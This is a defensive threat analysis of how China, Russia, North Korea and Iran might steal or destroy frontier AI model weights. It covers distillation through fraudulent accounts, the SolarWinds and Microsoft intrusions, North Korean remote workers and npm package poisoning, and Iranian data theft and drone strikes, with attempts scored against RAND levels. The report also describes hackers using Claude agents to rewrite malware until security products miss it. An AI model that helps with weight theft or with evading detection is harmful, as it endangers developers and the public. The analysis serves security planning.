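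Distillation also needs different skills from a break-in. The agencies describe Chinese companies sending requests through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide a customer's location, and sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers. CNAS reports that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. None of this requires a zero-day or a recruited employee. The defences also differ. The agencies recommend looking for suspicious patterns of use, subtly altering answers to suspected copiers and sharing information between companies. An air gap around the training cluster would not stop distillation, because the copiers use the same service as paying customers.

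CNAS cites an estimate that 16 million exchanges between Claude and three Chinese companies produced 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or about 50 billion to 133 billion per company if split equally. Epoch AI put one of the datasets behind DeepSeek's R1 model at 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS says the amount per company exceeds that dataset "by orders of magnitude", but by CNAS's own figures it is about 8 to 21 times as large.

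Some dates in the agencies' account are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and R1 came out early that year. They may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy casts more doubt on the dates than on the general accusation, which American developers had already made from their own records.

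The warning is weak evidence about whether Russia, Iran or North Korea could steal weights, because the NSA, CISA and FBI chose to write only about companies in China. Distillation on this scale is mainly useful to companies training models close to the frontier, and China has several of them. A White House memorandum from April 2026, quoted by CNAS, refers to foreign entities "principally based in China", so some may be based elsewhere. A few thousand prompts from an Iranian laboratory might also go unnoticed among millions of ordinary requests.

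Weaker states may not need to distil American models themselves. The agencies say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, so Iran or North Korea could benefit without running fraudulent accounts.

### The rankings side by side

The general rankings agree on the order more than on the distances between countries.

| Ranking | What it measures | China | Russia | Iran | North Korea |
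|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board, 2013 | Techniques and resources | Tiers V–VI of VI | Tiers V–VI of VI | Not placed | Not placed |
| Defense Science Board, 2017 | Whether US defences could prevent a catastrophic attack | Major power | Major power | Regional power | Regional power |
| IISS, 2021 | National cyber power | Second tier of three | Second tier of three | Third tier of three | Third tier of three |
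| Freilich, 2024 | Global cyber actors | Not compared here | Not compared here | Near the top of the second tier | Not compared here |

Every scheme that ranks both Russia and China places Russia alongside China, and the two schemes that rank all four countries place Iran and North Korea lower. This is reasonable evidence for the broad order, but it is weakened because the same advisory board produced two of the rankings and none was based on testing the countries against a common target. Analysts disagree about how far Iran and North Korea trail, and about whether Russia and China rank with the United States. The 2013 report puts all three in the highest tiers, while IISS puts Russia and China one tier below the United States.

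The Defense Science Board's tiers don't convert into RAND's levels. The board associates bribery by spies with Tier VI, the top of its scale, whereas RAND's experts thought even a crime syndicate had a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with bribes. A state that the board would have placed at Tier IV might therefore get the weights without moving up a tier, by bribing an AI developer's engineer who needs money to copy them.

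## Russia: the SolarWinds and Microsoft intrusions

When the Defense Science Board put Russia in its top tiers in 2013, the main public evidence it cited was a set of bugged typewriters. Two large intrusions since then provide much better evidence. The US and British governments attribute both to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. One went through SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and came to light in 2020. The other hit Microsoft, which found it in January 2024. Microsoft calls the SVR's hackers Midnight Blizzard, and other security companies call them APT29 or Cozy Bear. No one has reported that they took model weights in either case, but both operations reached the kinds of systems AI developers depend on.

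### The SolarWinds update

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. The company first reported that intruders were inside its systems by September 2019, and later revised the date to January 2019. The intruders tampered with the system that turns source code into a finished product, so SolarWinds digitally signed software that contained their malware. They practised with harmless code in autumn 2019 and inserted the malware in February 2020. Customers began installing it in March as part of a routine update.

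SolarWinds told regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed an infected version. The hackers pursued very few of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6 percent of 18,000. Every extra victim raised the risk of discovery, so the hackers had reason to be selective, but they had to work out which of those thousands of networks were worth entering.

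The security company FireEye uncovered the operation in December 2020, about nine months after the first infected update, while investigating a breach of its own network. Federal agencies with far larger security budgets had missed it.

In some victims' networks, the hackers also forged the tokens that Microsoft's cloud uses to recognise someone who has already logged in. With a forged token, a hacker can open whatever the real user could, without a password. RAND considers direct attacks on the encryption rare and very costly, and says attackers more often take over the system that issues credentials. Once a state has such a capability, using it again can be cheap. RAND thinks an attacker could do so 10,000 times a year in some circumstances.

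### An old test account at Microsoft

In late November 2023 the same group began a password spray against Microsoft, a technique that tries a few common passwords on many accounts. Microsoft found that the group had limited the number of accounts and attempts to avoid lockouts, and had routed its traffic through home internet connections to resemble ordinary users. The group guessed the password to an old test account that lacked multifactor authentication.

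From there the hackers took control of an old test application that still had high privileges in Microsoft's corporate network, and used it to give themselves access to staff mailboxes. They seem to have looked first for what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft's security team detected them on January 12, 2024, about six weeks after the guessing began. On January 19, Microsoft (2024) announced that the hackers had read a very small percentage of its email accounts, including those of senior executives and of security and legal staff.

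In January, Microsoft had no evidence that the group had reached source code, production systems or AI systems. In March 2024, Microsoft reported that the group had used passwords and other secrets from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. The group had also increased its password spraying as much as tenfold in February, after Microsoft had detected and disclosed the intrusion. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

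### Scoring the steps

The steps can be matched to attack vectors that RAND scores from 1 to 5 by chance of success. RAND itself classifies only the forged tokens, so the other matches are approximate.

| Step | RAND's vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds: infected update | Supply chain: services and equipment | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| SolarWinds: forged tokens | Encryption or authentication vulnerabilities | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
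| Microsoft: guessed password | Password brute-forcing and cracking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Microsoft: test application with high privileges | Incorrect configuration | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft: from the test account to mailboxes | Expanding illegitimate access | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Microsoft: from emailed secrets to source code | Exploitation of exposed credentials | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

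Multiplying the midpoints of the score ranges gives a rough chance of completing each chain. For the four Microsoft steps, the chance is about 1 percent for an amateur, 16 percent for a crime syndicate (OC3), 20 percent for a standard state operation (OC4) and 28 percent for a top-priority one (OC5). These figures shouldn't be taken literally because the steps are not independent, since a company that has neglected one old account has probably neglected others. But a syndicate's chances are close to those of a leading agency. The difference is larger for the two SolarWinds steps, at 21 percent for OC3 and 45 percent for OC4, but those steps don't distinguish OC4 from OC5.

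### How large were the operations?

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in 2021 that the company's analysts thought more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the SolarWinds attack, which would match the staffing of OC5. But Microsoft was one of the victims, so it had an interest in making the attacker sound formidable, and it did not publish a method that outsiders could check.

The operation lasted 15 to 23 months, depending on which start date is right, and so exceeded the year RAND allows for OC4. The operation's cost is unknown. If 1,000 people worked on it for a year at an assumed $40,000 each, wages alone would be $40 million, which is four times the OC4 ceiling but 4 percent of the OC5 ceiling. With 200 people, wages would be $8 million, and the operation would look like OC4. SolarWinds probably belongs above OC4, but this depends heavily on Smith's estimate of the headcount.

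The Microsoft intrusion was probably a routine OC4 operation by a service that didn't need to use anything better, though from outside it looked much smaller than SolarWinds. Ten experienced people with a few months and a good supply of proxy connections could have done everything Microsoft described, which would make it OC3. But Microsoft saw a "sustained, significant commitment" of resources and found that the group was also targeting other organisations.

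The password guessing is an example of the Defense Science Board's warning that strong attackers may choose crude methods. RAND estimates that such an attack costs a few dollars at most, and 6 percent of all passwords are among the thousand most common. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, also stole source code from Microsoft. RAND says both Lapsus$ and the SolarWinds hackers got past multifactor authentication, the second proof of identity that many companies require. An attacker's behavior after getting in is a somewhat better guide to its tier than how it got in. This behavior includes whom it ignores, what it searches for and whether it keeps trying after being caught.

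The intrusion also illustrates the ambiguity in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, because the SVR used a familiar technique but singled out one company. A security team facing the same attack would have to stop the password guessing before it could tell whether the standard applied.

RAND includes multifactor authentication in SL1, its lowest security level. Microsoft used it, but not on the account the SVR compromised. Fixing such gaps is the cheapest defense a developer has against Russia, but SL1 is not enough. If that account had been protected, the SVR would presumably have tried another account or a more expensive method.

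### Weights on a cloud provider's machines

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A developer in this position can protect its own offices well and still be exposed through its provider.

The emails stolen from Microsoft contained secrets, including some that customers had shared with it, and Microsoft had to warn those customers. If an engineer at an AI developer emailed a storage access key to the storage provider's support staff, an intelligence service reading the provider's email could log in as the developer without causing anything unusual on the developer's own network. A developer can reduce the danger by using keys that expire quickly and work only from approved machines.

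Forged tokens are harder to defend against because they undermine the login system. If a valid login is enough to read the weights, an attacker who can forge one doesn't need to trick or bribe anyone. Requiring a second person's approval would help, provided the attacker can't forge that too, and so would a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

The developer may also need its provider's help to notice a theft. Microsoft found the 2024 intrusion in logs of mailbox activity, a kind of logging it had made available to more customers only the year before. A developer choosing a provider should ask which logs it will be able to see itself.

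Neither case shows whether the SVR could have copied a frontier model, because emails and source code are much easier to take unnoticed than terabytes of weights. The group also had access to Microsoft's internal systems for some time, but the evidence available in March 2024 suggested that it had not reached the systems that served customers. This is a mildly encouraging sign about the separation between a provider's office systems and its cloud, though the SolarWinds hackers reached victims' cloud resources by another route.

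### Claude as a tool for Russian hackers

By 2026, what appears to be the same group was using a frontier model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude at every stage. The hackers used the model through Anthropic's service and did not steal its weights. Anthropic says its identification of the group is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a more cautious claim than a government attribution.

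The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. Other agents tested whether security products could detect the group's malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. The human operators intervened mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. In another part of the campaign, the group took over the systems of at least three hotel Wi-Fi suppliers and redirected guests to its own servers, hoping to infect the devices of Ukrainian officials and drone makers.

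Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because criminals and lone activists now run campaigns that recently needed a skilled team. In a separate analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic found that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk from low-risk actors. Both findings come from one company's view of its own customers, but they reinforce the lesson of the Microsoft intrusion, which began with a guessed password. They also weaken RAND's use of headcount, because an operation with OC3 staffing could have OC4 effects if AI agents do the work of 50 people.

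The campaign gives Russia reasons both for and against stealing a model. The SVR got useful work out of Claude with only some accounts, but Anthropic was able to close them. The hackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. A stolen copy of Fable or Mythos would be more capable, and nobody could cut off the SVR's access to it.

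### With China or below it

The SolarWinds intrusion is a good reason to put Russia in the same tier as China. The SVR created a flaw in a trusted product, which is what the Defense Science Board expected of its Tier V attackers, then chose its victims carefully and stayed hidden for most of a year. An AI developer whose defences are too weak to stop China would be unwise to rely on them against the SVR. The infected update alone would prove little, because RAND gives crime syndicates a 60 to 80 percent chance of succeeding with a supply chain attack, but the scale and patience of the whole operation are stronger evidence.

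Russia's priorities look different from China's. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that Midnight Blizzard's objectives rarely change and that it gathers intelligence to support Russian foreign policy. It does target IT companies, often to get into their customers' systems. The 2026 campaign, which focused mainly on Ukraine and military drones, fits this pattern. Chinese companies wanted the model itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's accusation that seven China-based laboratories attacked its models and that Alibaba alone accounted for more than 151 million exchanges.

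This comparison is limited because the Chinese cases involve companies distilling a model, while the Russian one involves spies, so the Chinese cases are little evidence of what Chinese spies want. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) also points out that Anthropic gives no overall figures for the misuse it detects. The Russian group did steal technology related to AI. It took the complete development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. An intelligence service willing to do that for a drone vision system would probably see the use of a frontier model.

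Russia's shortage of chips would do little to stop it from running a stolen model for a few hundred hackers. Thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold one terabyte of weights, and 38 can hold three terabytes, though running the model takes some additional memory. The Russian company Yandex announced three supercomputers in 2021 with more than 3,000 Nvidia A100 chips in total. Export controls have made it harder for Russia to buy more, but they came too late to keep it from getting enough for this purpose.

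A developer planning its defences therefore has little reason to treat Russia as an easier opponent than China. It can reasonably expect fewer Russian attempts, since the war in Ukraine takes up so much of the SVR's attention and Russia has no AI industry comparable to China's that would use the weights. But that could change quickly if the SVR lost access to commercial models and decided it needed its own.

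## North Korea: hired workers and a compromised software package

Most North Korean operations have to bring in money, so they are usually cheaper than those of Russia's SVR and aimed at many companies at once. The SVR chooses its targets carefully and can wait for months. North Koreans hold remote jobs at Western companies under false names. In March 2026, a North Korean group added malicious code to Axios, a free JavaScript package, and that code ran in one of OpenAI's build processes. Both methods get North Korea inside technology companies with less skill than the SolarWinds operation required.

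### The remote worker scheme

A North Korean programmer, often living in China or Russia, applies for a remote job under an American's stolen or borrowed identity. If the company makes an offer, it ships a laptop to a US address. A paid helper there plugs it in beside dozens of others, in what investigators call a laptop farm, and installs software that lets the programmer control it from abroad. To the employer, the new hire seems to be logging in from, say, Arizona. The North Korean government takes most of the salary.

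One of these helpers was Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman whom a US court sentenced to more than eight years in prison in July 2025. According to the Justice Department, her operation involved jobs at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. The security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that such workers had infiltrated in the year to mid-2025, over three times as many as the year before. The two counts may overlap, but neither includes employers that never noticed, so the real total is probably higher than either.

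Even KnowBe4, a security company that trains other firms' staff to recognise scams, hired a North Korean in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. Its security team became suspicious when the worker's new laptop started loading malware, and cut it off within about half an hour.

In June 2025, the Justice Department said that someone in the scheme had opened files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The files included export-controlled technical data. The contractor does not develop frontier models, so this is weak evidence about model weights, but it shows that some of these workers gain access to sensitive data as well as a salary.

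### Mass applications on RAND's scale

RAND scores candidate placement at 1 for attackers up to and including crime syndicates (OC3) and at 3 for a standard state operation (OC4). The remote workers appear to contradict this. One programmer with a helper, a stolen identity and a few weeks has roughly the resources of OC2, and hundreds of companies have hired such people.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because RAND scores the chance of success against one target, and a scheme that is very good at getting people hired can still rarely get them near a model. In an invented example, an AI developer receives 20 North Korean applications in a year, each with a 2 percent chance of leading to a job. The chance of at least one hire is about 33 percent, which would score a 2 if the 20 applications count as a single operation. But a hire counts only if it brings the attacker closer to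 the weights. If one job in ten does so, the chance falls to about 4 percent and the score returns to 1.

RAND's budgets also fit the scheme badly. They are based on what an attacker spends on an operation, but here the victim pays the attacker a salary. North Korea can keep a worker at a company for years at no net cost, and it loses little when an employer catches one. On an ascending scale, only rich and patient attackers can place workers inside a company, yet North Korea does a crude version of this at a profit.

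A programmer who applied with OC2 resources could also become an OC3 threat on the first day at work, without North Korea spending anything more, because RAND puts well-placed insiders in OC3.

A state could also train a machine learning researcher for years, give them a real degree and a career history that withstands checks, and send them to work in the developer's office. RAND thinks an OC4 operation has about an even chance of achieving this kind of slow, targeted placement. North Korea's remote workers are little evidence that it could do this, since many of them depend on never meeting their colleagues. A developer has good reason to treat North Korea as a top-tier attacker when checking identities, but less reason to expect a top-tier spy among its senior researchers. Handing over every laptop in person would defeat much of the remote-worker scheme but would not stop a trained researcher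 who comes into the office.

### Jobs with and without access to the weights

Suppose a developer unknowingly hires two North Korean workers. The first maintains the company's public website and has no permission to read the weights, but has a company laptop, the staff directory and access to internal messaging, and can send colleagues a file they will probably trust. To steal the model, this worker would still have to take over someone else's account, reach the right server and copy the data out. The second maintains the servers that run the model and already has a login that can read the weights, so only the controls on copying could prevent the theft.

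The website job may still give a worker enough access to steal research know-how, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note can sometimes be passed on in a brief conversation. North Korea could then sell any know-how it lacks the chips to use.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes state-compromised insiders, and both workers would fall under that exclusion. The term most naturally describes an honest employee whom a government later recruits or threatens. These workers served the government before they applied, but its control over them is at least as strong as it would be over such an employee, so any sensible reading of the term covers them.

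ASL-3 covers the screening of applicants because mass applications are an untargeted technique, but it doesn't cover what a worker could do if the screening failed. That gap matters because screening can fail, as it did at KnowBe4, which discovered its North Korean hire only after it had sent the laptop.

### How the Axios attack worked

JavaScript programmers download packages from a registry called npm. Axios, which helps programs send requests over the web, is one of the most popular. The two release lines that the hackers compromised are usually downloaded more than 100 million and 83 million times a week.

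Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, described how the attack began in a post-mortem quoted in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026). Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited him to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. Its channels shared the company's LinkedIn posts, and its members seemed to include company staff and other open-source maintainers. The hackers then scheduled a video call with what appeared to be a group of people. During the call, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item, which gave the hackers remote control of his machine and the login they needed to publish new versions of Axios.

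| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| About two weeks before | The hackers start working on Saayman |
| March 30, 05:57 | They publish a harmless version of a decoy package |
| March 31, 00:21 | They publish a version of Axios that installs a malicious version of the decoy |
| Around 01:00 | They poison a second release line; outsiders detect the attack, and the hackers delete users' warnings |
| 01:38 | Another Axios developer raises the alarm and contacts npm |
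| 03:15 | npm removes the poisoned versions of Axios |
| 03:29 | npm removes the decoy |

The hackers added the decoy to the list of packages that Axios needs but left Axios's own code unchanged, so programs that used Axios kept working normally. The decoy ran a script as soon as anyone installed it. The script fetched a backdoor for Windows, macOS or Linux, then deleted itself and put a clean file in its place. The backdoor contacted the hackers' server every 60 seconds for instructions, and could list files and run other programs.

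There is good evidence that a North Korean group was responsible. Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, attribute the attack to UNC1069, Google's label for a financially motivated group linked to North Korea. The backdoor was an improved version of one the group had used before, and the hackers' server had connections from a VPN node that the group had also used. Microsoft (2026) traced the account behind the decoy to the infrastructure of Sapphire Sleet, its name for a North Korean state group that it treats as overlapping with UNC1069. Google and Microsoft examined many of the same files, but each also drew on its own records of the group's past attacks, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one company's attribution would be. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise Impacts Axios Node Package Manager* (2026), an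 alert from the US cybersecurity agency, gives cleanup advice but does not attribute the attack to anyone.

### What the hackers reached at OpenAI

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* reports that OpenAI was one of many organisations affected. An automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps downloaded and ran the compromised version of Axios. The process had access to the certificate used to prove that ChatGPT's desktop app, the Atlas browser and the Codex coding tools come from OpenAI.

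OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably did not get the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the process loaded the certificate. OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It hired outside investigators, replaced the certificate, checked that nobody had used the old one to approve unexpected software, and gave Mac users until May 8 to update their apps. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property. Since the malware ran in an OpenAI process, the finding about systems presumably means that the hackers got no further than that process.

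The signing process was still several steps from the weights, because a system that builds apps doesn't need access to a frontier model. The hackers would still have had to find a password or key that worked elsewhere, use it to reach a server holding the weights, and copy terabytes without anyone noticing. Alternatively, they might have used the certificate to send OpenAI employees a fake ChatGPT update that carried the company's signature.

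RAND would not count an attack as successful if it only ran code on a company device with no useful permissions. If the certificate was safe, the Axios attack on OpenAI probably did not succeed by that standard. It might have succeeded at a company that keeps its cloud passwords in the same place as its build tools. Larsen and colleagues warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen secrets could be circulating after this and similar attacks, and some may belong to suppliers that AI developers depend on.

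OpenAI traced its exposure to a configuration mistake. The process used a label that could point to new code instead of one fixed version, and it accepted packages no matter how new they were. CISA recommends waiting seven days before installing a new release. Even a one-day wait would have kept out the poisoned versions of Axios, which were available for less than three hours.

A waiting period works only if someone else notices the attack first. RAND describes a 2018 case in which malicious code in another popular npm package went unnoticed for nearly two months and was downloaded 8 million times. OpenAI sped up its adoption of waiting periods after the Axios compromise, according to its *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), which describes a later attack through another project's packages. The later attack also led OpenAI to revoke a signing certificate, with a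 deadline of June 12. Whoever was behind it, two such incidents within months suggest that state and criminal hackers will keep reaching AI developers' build systems, including those of developers that take security seriously.

### The level of the Axios attack

The Axios attack looks like an OC3 operation. The hackers needed people to play the fake company's staff, write malware for three operating systems and run the servers, but ten experienced people could have done that in a couple of months. If each earned $40,000 a year, two months of wages would come to about $67,000, far below the OC3 ceiling of $1 million. None of the steps described by Saayman, Google or Microsoft required a zero-day.

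In the weeks before the Axios attack, another group, known as TeamPCP, carried out similar attacks. It poisoned packages linked to several projects, including LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models. Larsen and colleagues say TeamPCP used the access to steal passwords and prepare extortion. The North Korean hackers had a state's protection from arrest, which is typical of OC4, but the Axios attack did not depend on that protection.

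IISS doubted in 2021 that North Korea could sustain its operations, but its hackers have at least kept going since. Eleven weeks after the Axios attack, they took over another maintainer's account and poisoned more than 140 packages belonging to Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents. Microsoft (2026) attributes that attack to Sapphire Sleet with high confidence. The hackers again published a harmless decoy first and replaced it with a malicious version about 18 hours later.

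The Mastra attack is more worrying for AI developers because the hackers sorted their victims after infecting them. The malware listed the programs on each victim's computer and looked for 166 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. On machines that seemed valuable, the hackers took over manually, installed a second backdoor and gave themselves full control of Windows. A group that does this could recognise an AI company's computer as easily as a bank's.

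Both attacks were easier to detect than SolarWinds. Outsiders noticed the poisoned Axios release after about 40 minutes, while the SVR's malware stayed hidden for about nine months. A thief can empty a wallet in minutes, but such a short intrusion is much less useful for stealing weights, since copying out terabytes can take days. A backdoor on an unchecked machine could outlast the poisoned package, but the hackers would then need patience they didn't show in either attack.

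### Money and model weights

North Korea's hackers have good reasons to prefer stealing cryptocurrency to stealing AI models. Microsoft says cryptocurrency theft is Sapphire Sleet's main motive, and that the technology the group looks for also concerns cryptocurrency trading and blockchains. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That theft was worth more than the entire budget RAND assumes for an OC5 operation, and two to four times what the country allegedly spends on hacking. Reassigning a team that can steal such sums to model weights would mean giving up that income, and weights earn nothing until someone uses, sells or ransoms them.

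North Korea's hackers are after technology as well as money. In July 2024, the United States, Britain and South Korea warned that another North Korean group, Andariel, was stealing defence, aerospace and nuclear information to advance the country's weapons programs. US prosecutors said that Andariel had paid for some of its spying by extorting American hospitals. North Korean hackers who are looking for money could pass their access on to a group like Andariel, which evidently steals technology for the government to use.

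North Korea could probably run a stolen model on a small scale. Nevo and colleagues list only two requirements for misusing stolen weights: computing power and the model's architecture. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. Renting 16 chips, enough for a one-terabyte model, would cost about $420,000 a year at an assumed $3 an hour each. Sanctions bar North Korea from renting them openly, but it already gets its programmers hired under false names and could presumably open a cloud account the same way. The cloud provider might notice, so buying smuggled chips would be safer, though slower.

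North Korea already has uses for a capable model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean remote workers were relying on Claude to pass interviews and do their jobs, and that some seemed unable to write code or professional English without it. Anthropic could not cut off access to a stolen copy, but a free open-weight model could do much of the same work, and nobody could cut that off either. North Korea has more reason to steal a model that finds software flaws, such as OpenAI's Astra, because hackers can use those flaws to steal cryptocurrency. As models get better at hacking, a government that wants only money has more reason to steal one.

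Selling the weights would be harder than using them. The most likely buyers are companies or governments that could run the model but not build it, and they would have to trust that the files were genuine. A buyer might also want to keep a deal with North Korea secret, which limits how widely the hackers could advertise.

North Korea could demand a ransom for stolen weights without having the chips to run the model or finding a buyer for it. The FBI warned in January 2025 that North Korean remote workers had copied employers' source code and threatened to release it unless the companies paid. The same threat would be far more serious with a frontier model, because publication would make the model permanently available to anyone. But a developer could never be sure that the hackers had deleted their copy, and US sanctions prohibit paying North Korea. The returns also look modest, since a $75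 million ransom reported in 2024, a record at the time, was a twentieth of the amount stolen from Bybit.

For now, North Korea is therefore more likely to come across a chance to steal weights by accident than to spend years planning the theft. A worker who took a job for the salary, or a hacker looking for cryptocurrency wallets, might discover that they had access to an AI developer's network and report it. The government could then assign a much larger team to an intrusion that had taken almost no resources to start. A developer that classed the first intruder as OC2 or OC3 and responded slowly could soon face an OC4 operation already inside its network.

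## Iran: university data theft and attacks on infrastructure

North Korean hackers mostly seek money, but the best-documented theft that the United States attributes to Iran was of research. US prosecutors say that hackers working for the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran, took about 31 terabytes of data from universities between 2013 and 2017. That is many times the size of a frontier model's weights, though the hackers used simple methods. Iran did far more damage in 2026, when its drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf, but drone strikes can't steal model weights.

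### The Mabna campaign

The Mabna Institute was founded around 2013 to get foreign research for Iranian universities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*. It hired freelance hackers and carried out many of its intrusions for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military that also gathers intelligence. The department charged nine people in 2018 and added eight more in *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026). The charges are allegations, and the first nine defendants were fugitives when the department announced the charges against them.

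| | 2018 charges | 2026 charges |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 9 | 17 |
| US universities | 144 | 144 |
| Foreign universities | 176 | 178 |
| Companies | 47 | At least 53 |
| Professors' accounts targeted | More than 100,000 | More than 100,000 |
| Professors' accounts compromised | About 8,000 | About 8,000 |
| Data taken from universities | About 31.5 terabytes | About 31.5 terabytes |

The hackers first looked up what a professor had published. They then sent an email that seemed to come from a professor at another university, expressing interest in a recent article and linking to others. The links led to a copy of the login page of the victim's own university. Professors who thought the system had logged them out would type in their passwords, which went to the hackers. This worked on about 8 percent of the targeted accounts.

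The hackers attacked companies and government agencies with password spraying, the method the SVR later used on Microsoft. They copied whole mailboxes and often set up rules that forwarded new messages to them. Their victims included 11 American technology companies, which the department did not name.

Some of the stolen material went on sale in Iran. One website sold academic papers, and another let customers log in to foreign university libraries through professors' accounts.

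### Why 31 terabytes is a poor measure of skill

The hackers took as much data as 31 copies of a one-terabyte model, or about ten copies of a three-terabyte one. But they took it from about 320 universities, an average of 98 gigabytes each, or a tenth of the smaller model. Over five years, data left these networks at a combined average of about 1.6 megabits per second. At that speed, copying a one-terabyte model would take about two months, and the whole file would have to leave one developer's network unnoticed.

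Academic papers are also easier to steal than weights. Thousands of people download articles from a university library, so a stolen account doing the same looks fairly normal, whereas few people at an AI developer ever need to copy a full set of weights. A thief who loses access partway through can still use the articles already downloaded, but half a weight file is nearly worthless.

Most of the victims had weak security. The FBI's *Malicious cyber activity of Iran-based Mabna Institute* (2018) describes organisations that often lacked multifactor authentication and allowed passwords such as "Winter2018". If a login required a second proof of identity, the attackers could confirm that a password was right but generally could not log in. They could then look for a less-used login method that did not require a second proof.

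AI developers should take that last trick seriously, because the SVR got into Microsoft through a similar gap. But the SVR disguised its guessing, whereas the FBI told companies to look for thousands of rapid login attempts from a single address, which a well-run security team should easily spot.

The Mabna case provides no evidence that its hackers could have defeated controls like Anthropic's, which require more than a password to reach the weights. They had many easier victims, so they may never have needed to try to defeat such controls.

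The hack of the television company HBO is better evidence of what members of the group could do when they concentrated on a single target. Prosecutors say six of the 17 defendants took part, and that one of them tried to extort about $6 million in Bitcoin after stealing the company's data. HBO was probably an easier target than a frontier AI developer.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. AWS said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near the third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure. The Uptime Institute, a data centre research organisation, considers this the first confirmed military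 attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones damage two AWS sites in the UAE and one in Bahrain | AWS |
| March 24 | AWS service in Bahrain is down again after drone attacks in the region | AWS |
| Late March | The Revolutionary Guard lists 18 companies as potential targets | The Guard |
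| April | Disruption at a second group of data centres takes all of AWS's Bahrain region offline | AWS |
| July | The Guard says it hit Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles | Iranian state-linked media |
| September 15 | AWS says it cannot restore the Bahrain region or part of the UAE region | AWS |

AWS divides each region into several zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. In Bahrain, the damage affected more than one zone and exceeded what the system was designed to withstand. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, is permanently lost. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

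The July strike is the least certain of these events. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) relays an Iranian claim. AWS had already lost the Bahrain region in April, so another strike would have made little difference to customers.

Iran has continued to threaten the industry. In October, the speaker of its parliament warned governments and firms in the Gulf against giving money, land or energy to AI companies that aid attacks on Iran, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). A report by Iran's Mehr News Agency, *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* ("The shadow of war over the region's AI infrastructure"), discusses a huge AI campus near Abu Dhabi, in which OpenAI is a partner, as a potential target if fighting resumes. The UAE is considering spreading the campus over several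 sites and putting parts of it underground, according to Reuters reporting in The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

### Theft and sabotage

RAND's levels rate attackers on their ability to steal weights, not on their ability to destroy the building that houses them. Iran could rank well below China and Russia on this scale and still be the most dangerous of the four countries to a data centre in Abu Dhabi. A developer that reads a low tier as "low threat" could spend sensibly on protecting its weights but still lose the machines that run them to a physical attack.

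Defending against theft partly conflicts with defending against missile strikes. A developer should keep the weights in as few places as possible to prevent theft, but it needs copies in several distant places to survive a strike, and each copy gives a thief another target. It can reduce this conflict by using Gulf data centres only for models whose theft it could tolerate.

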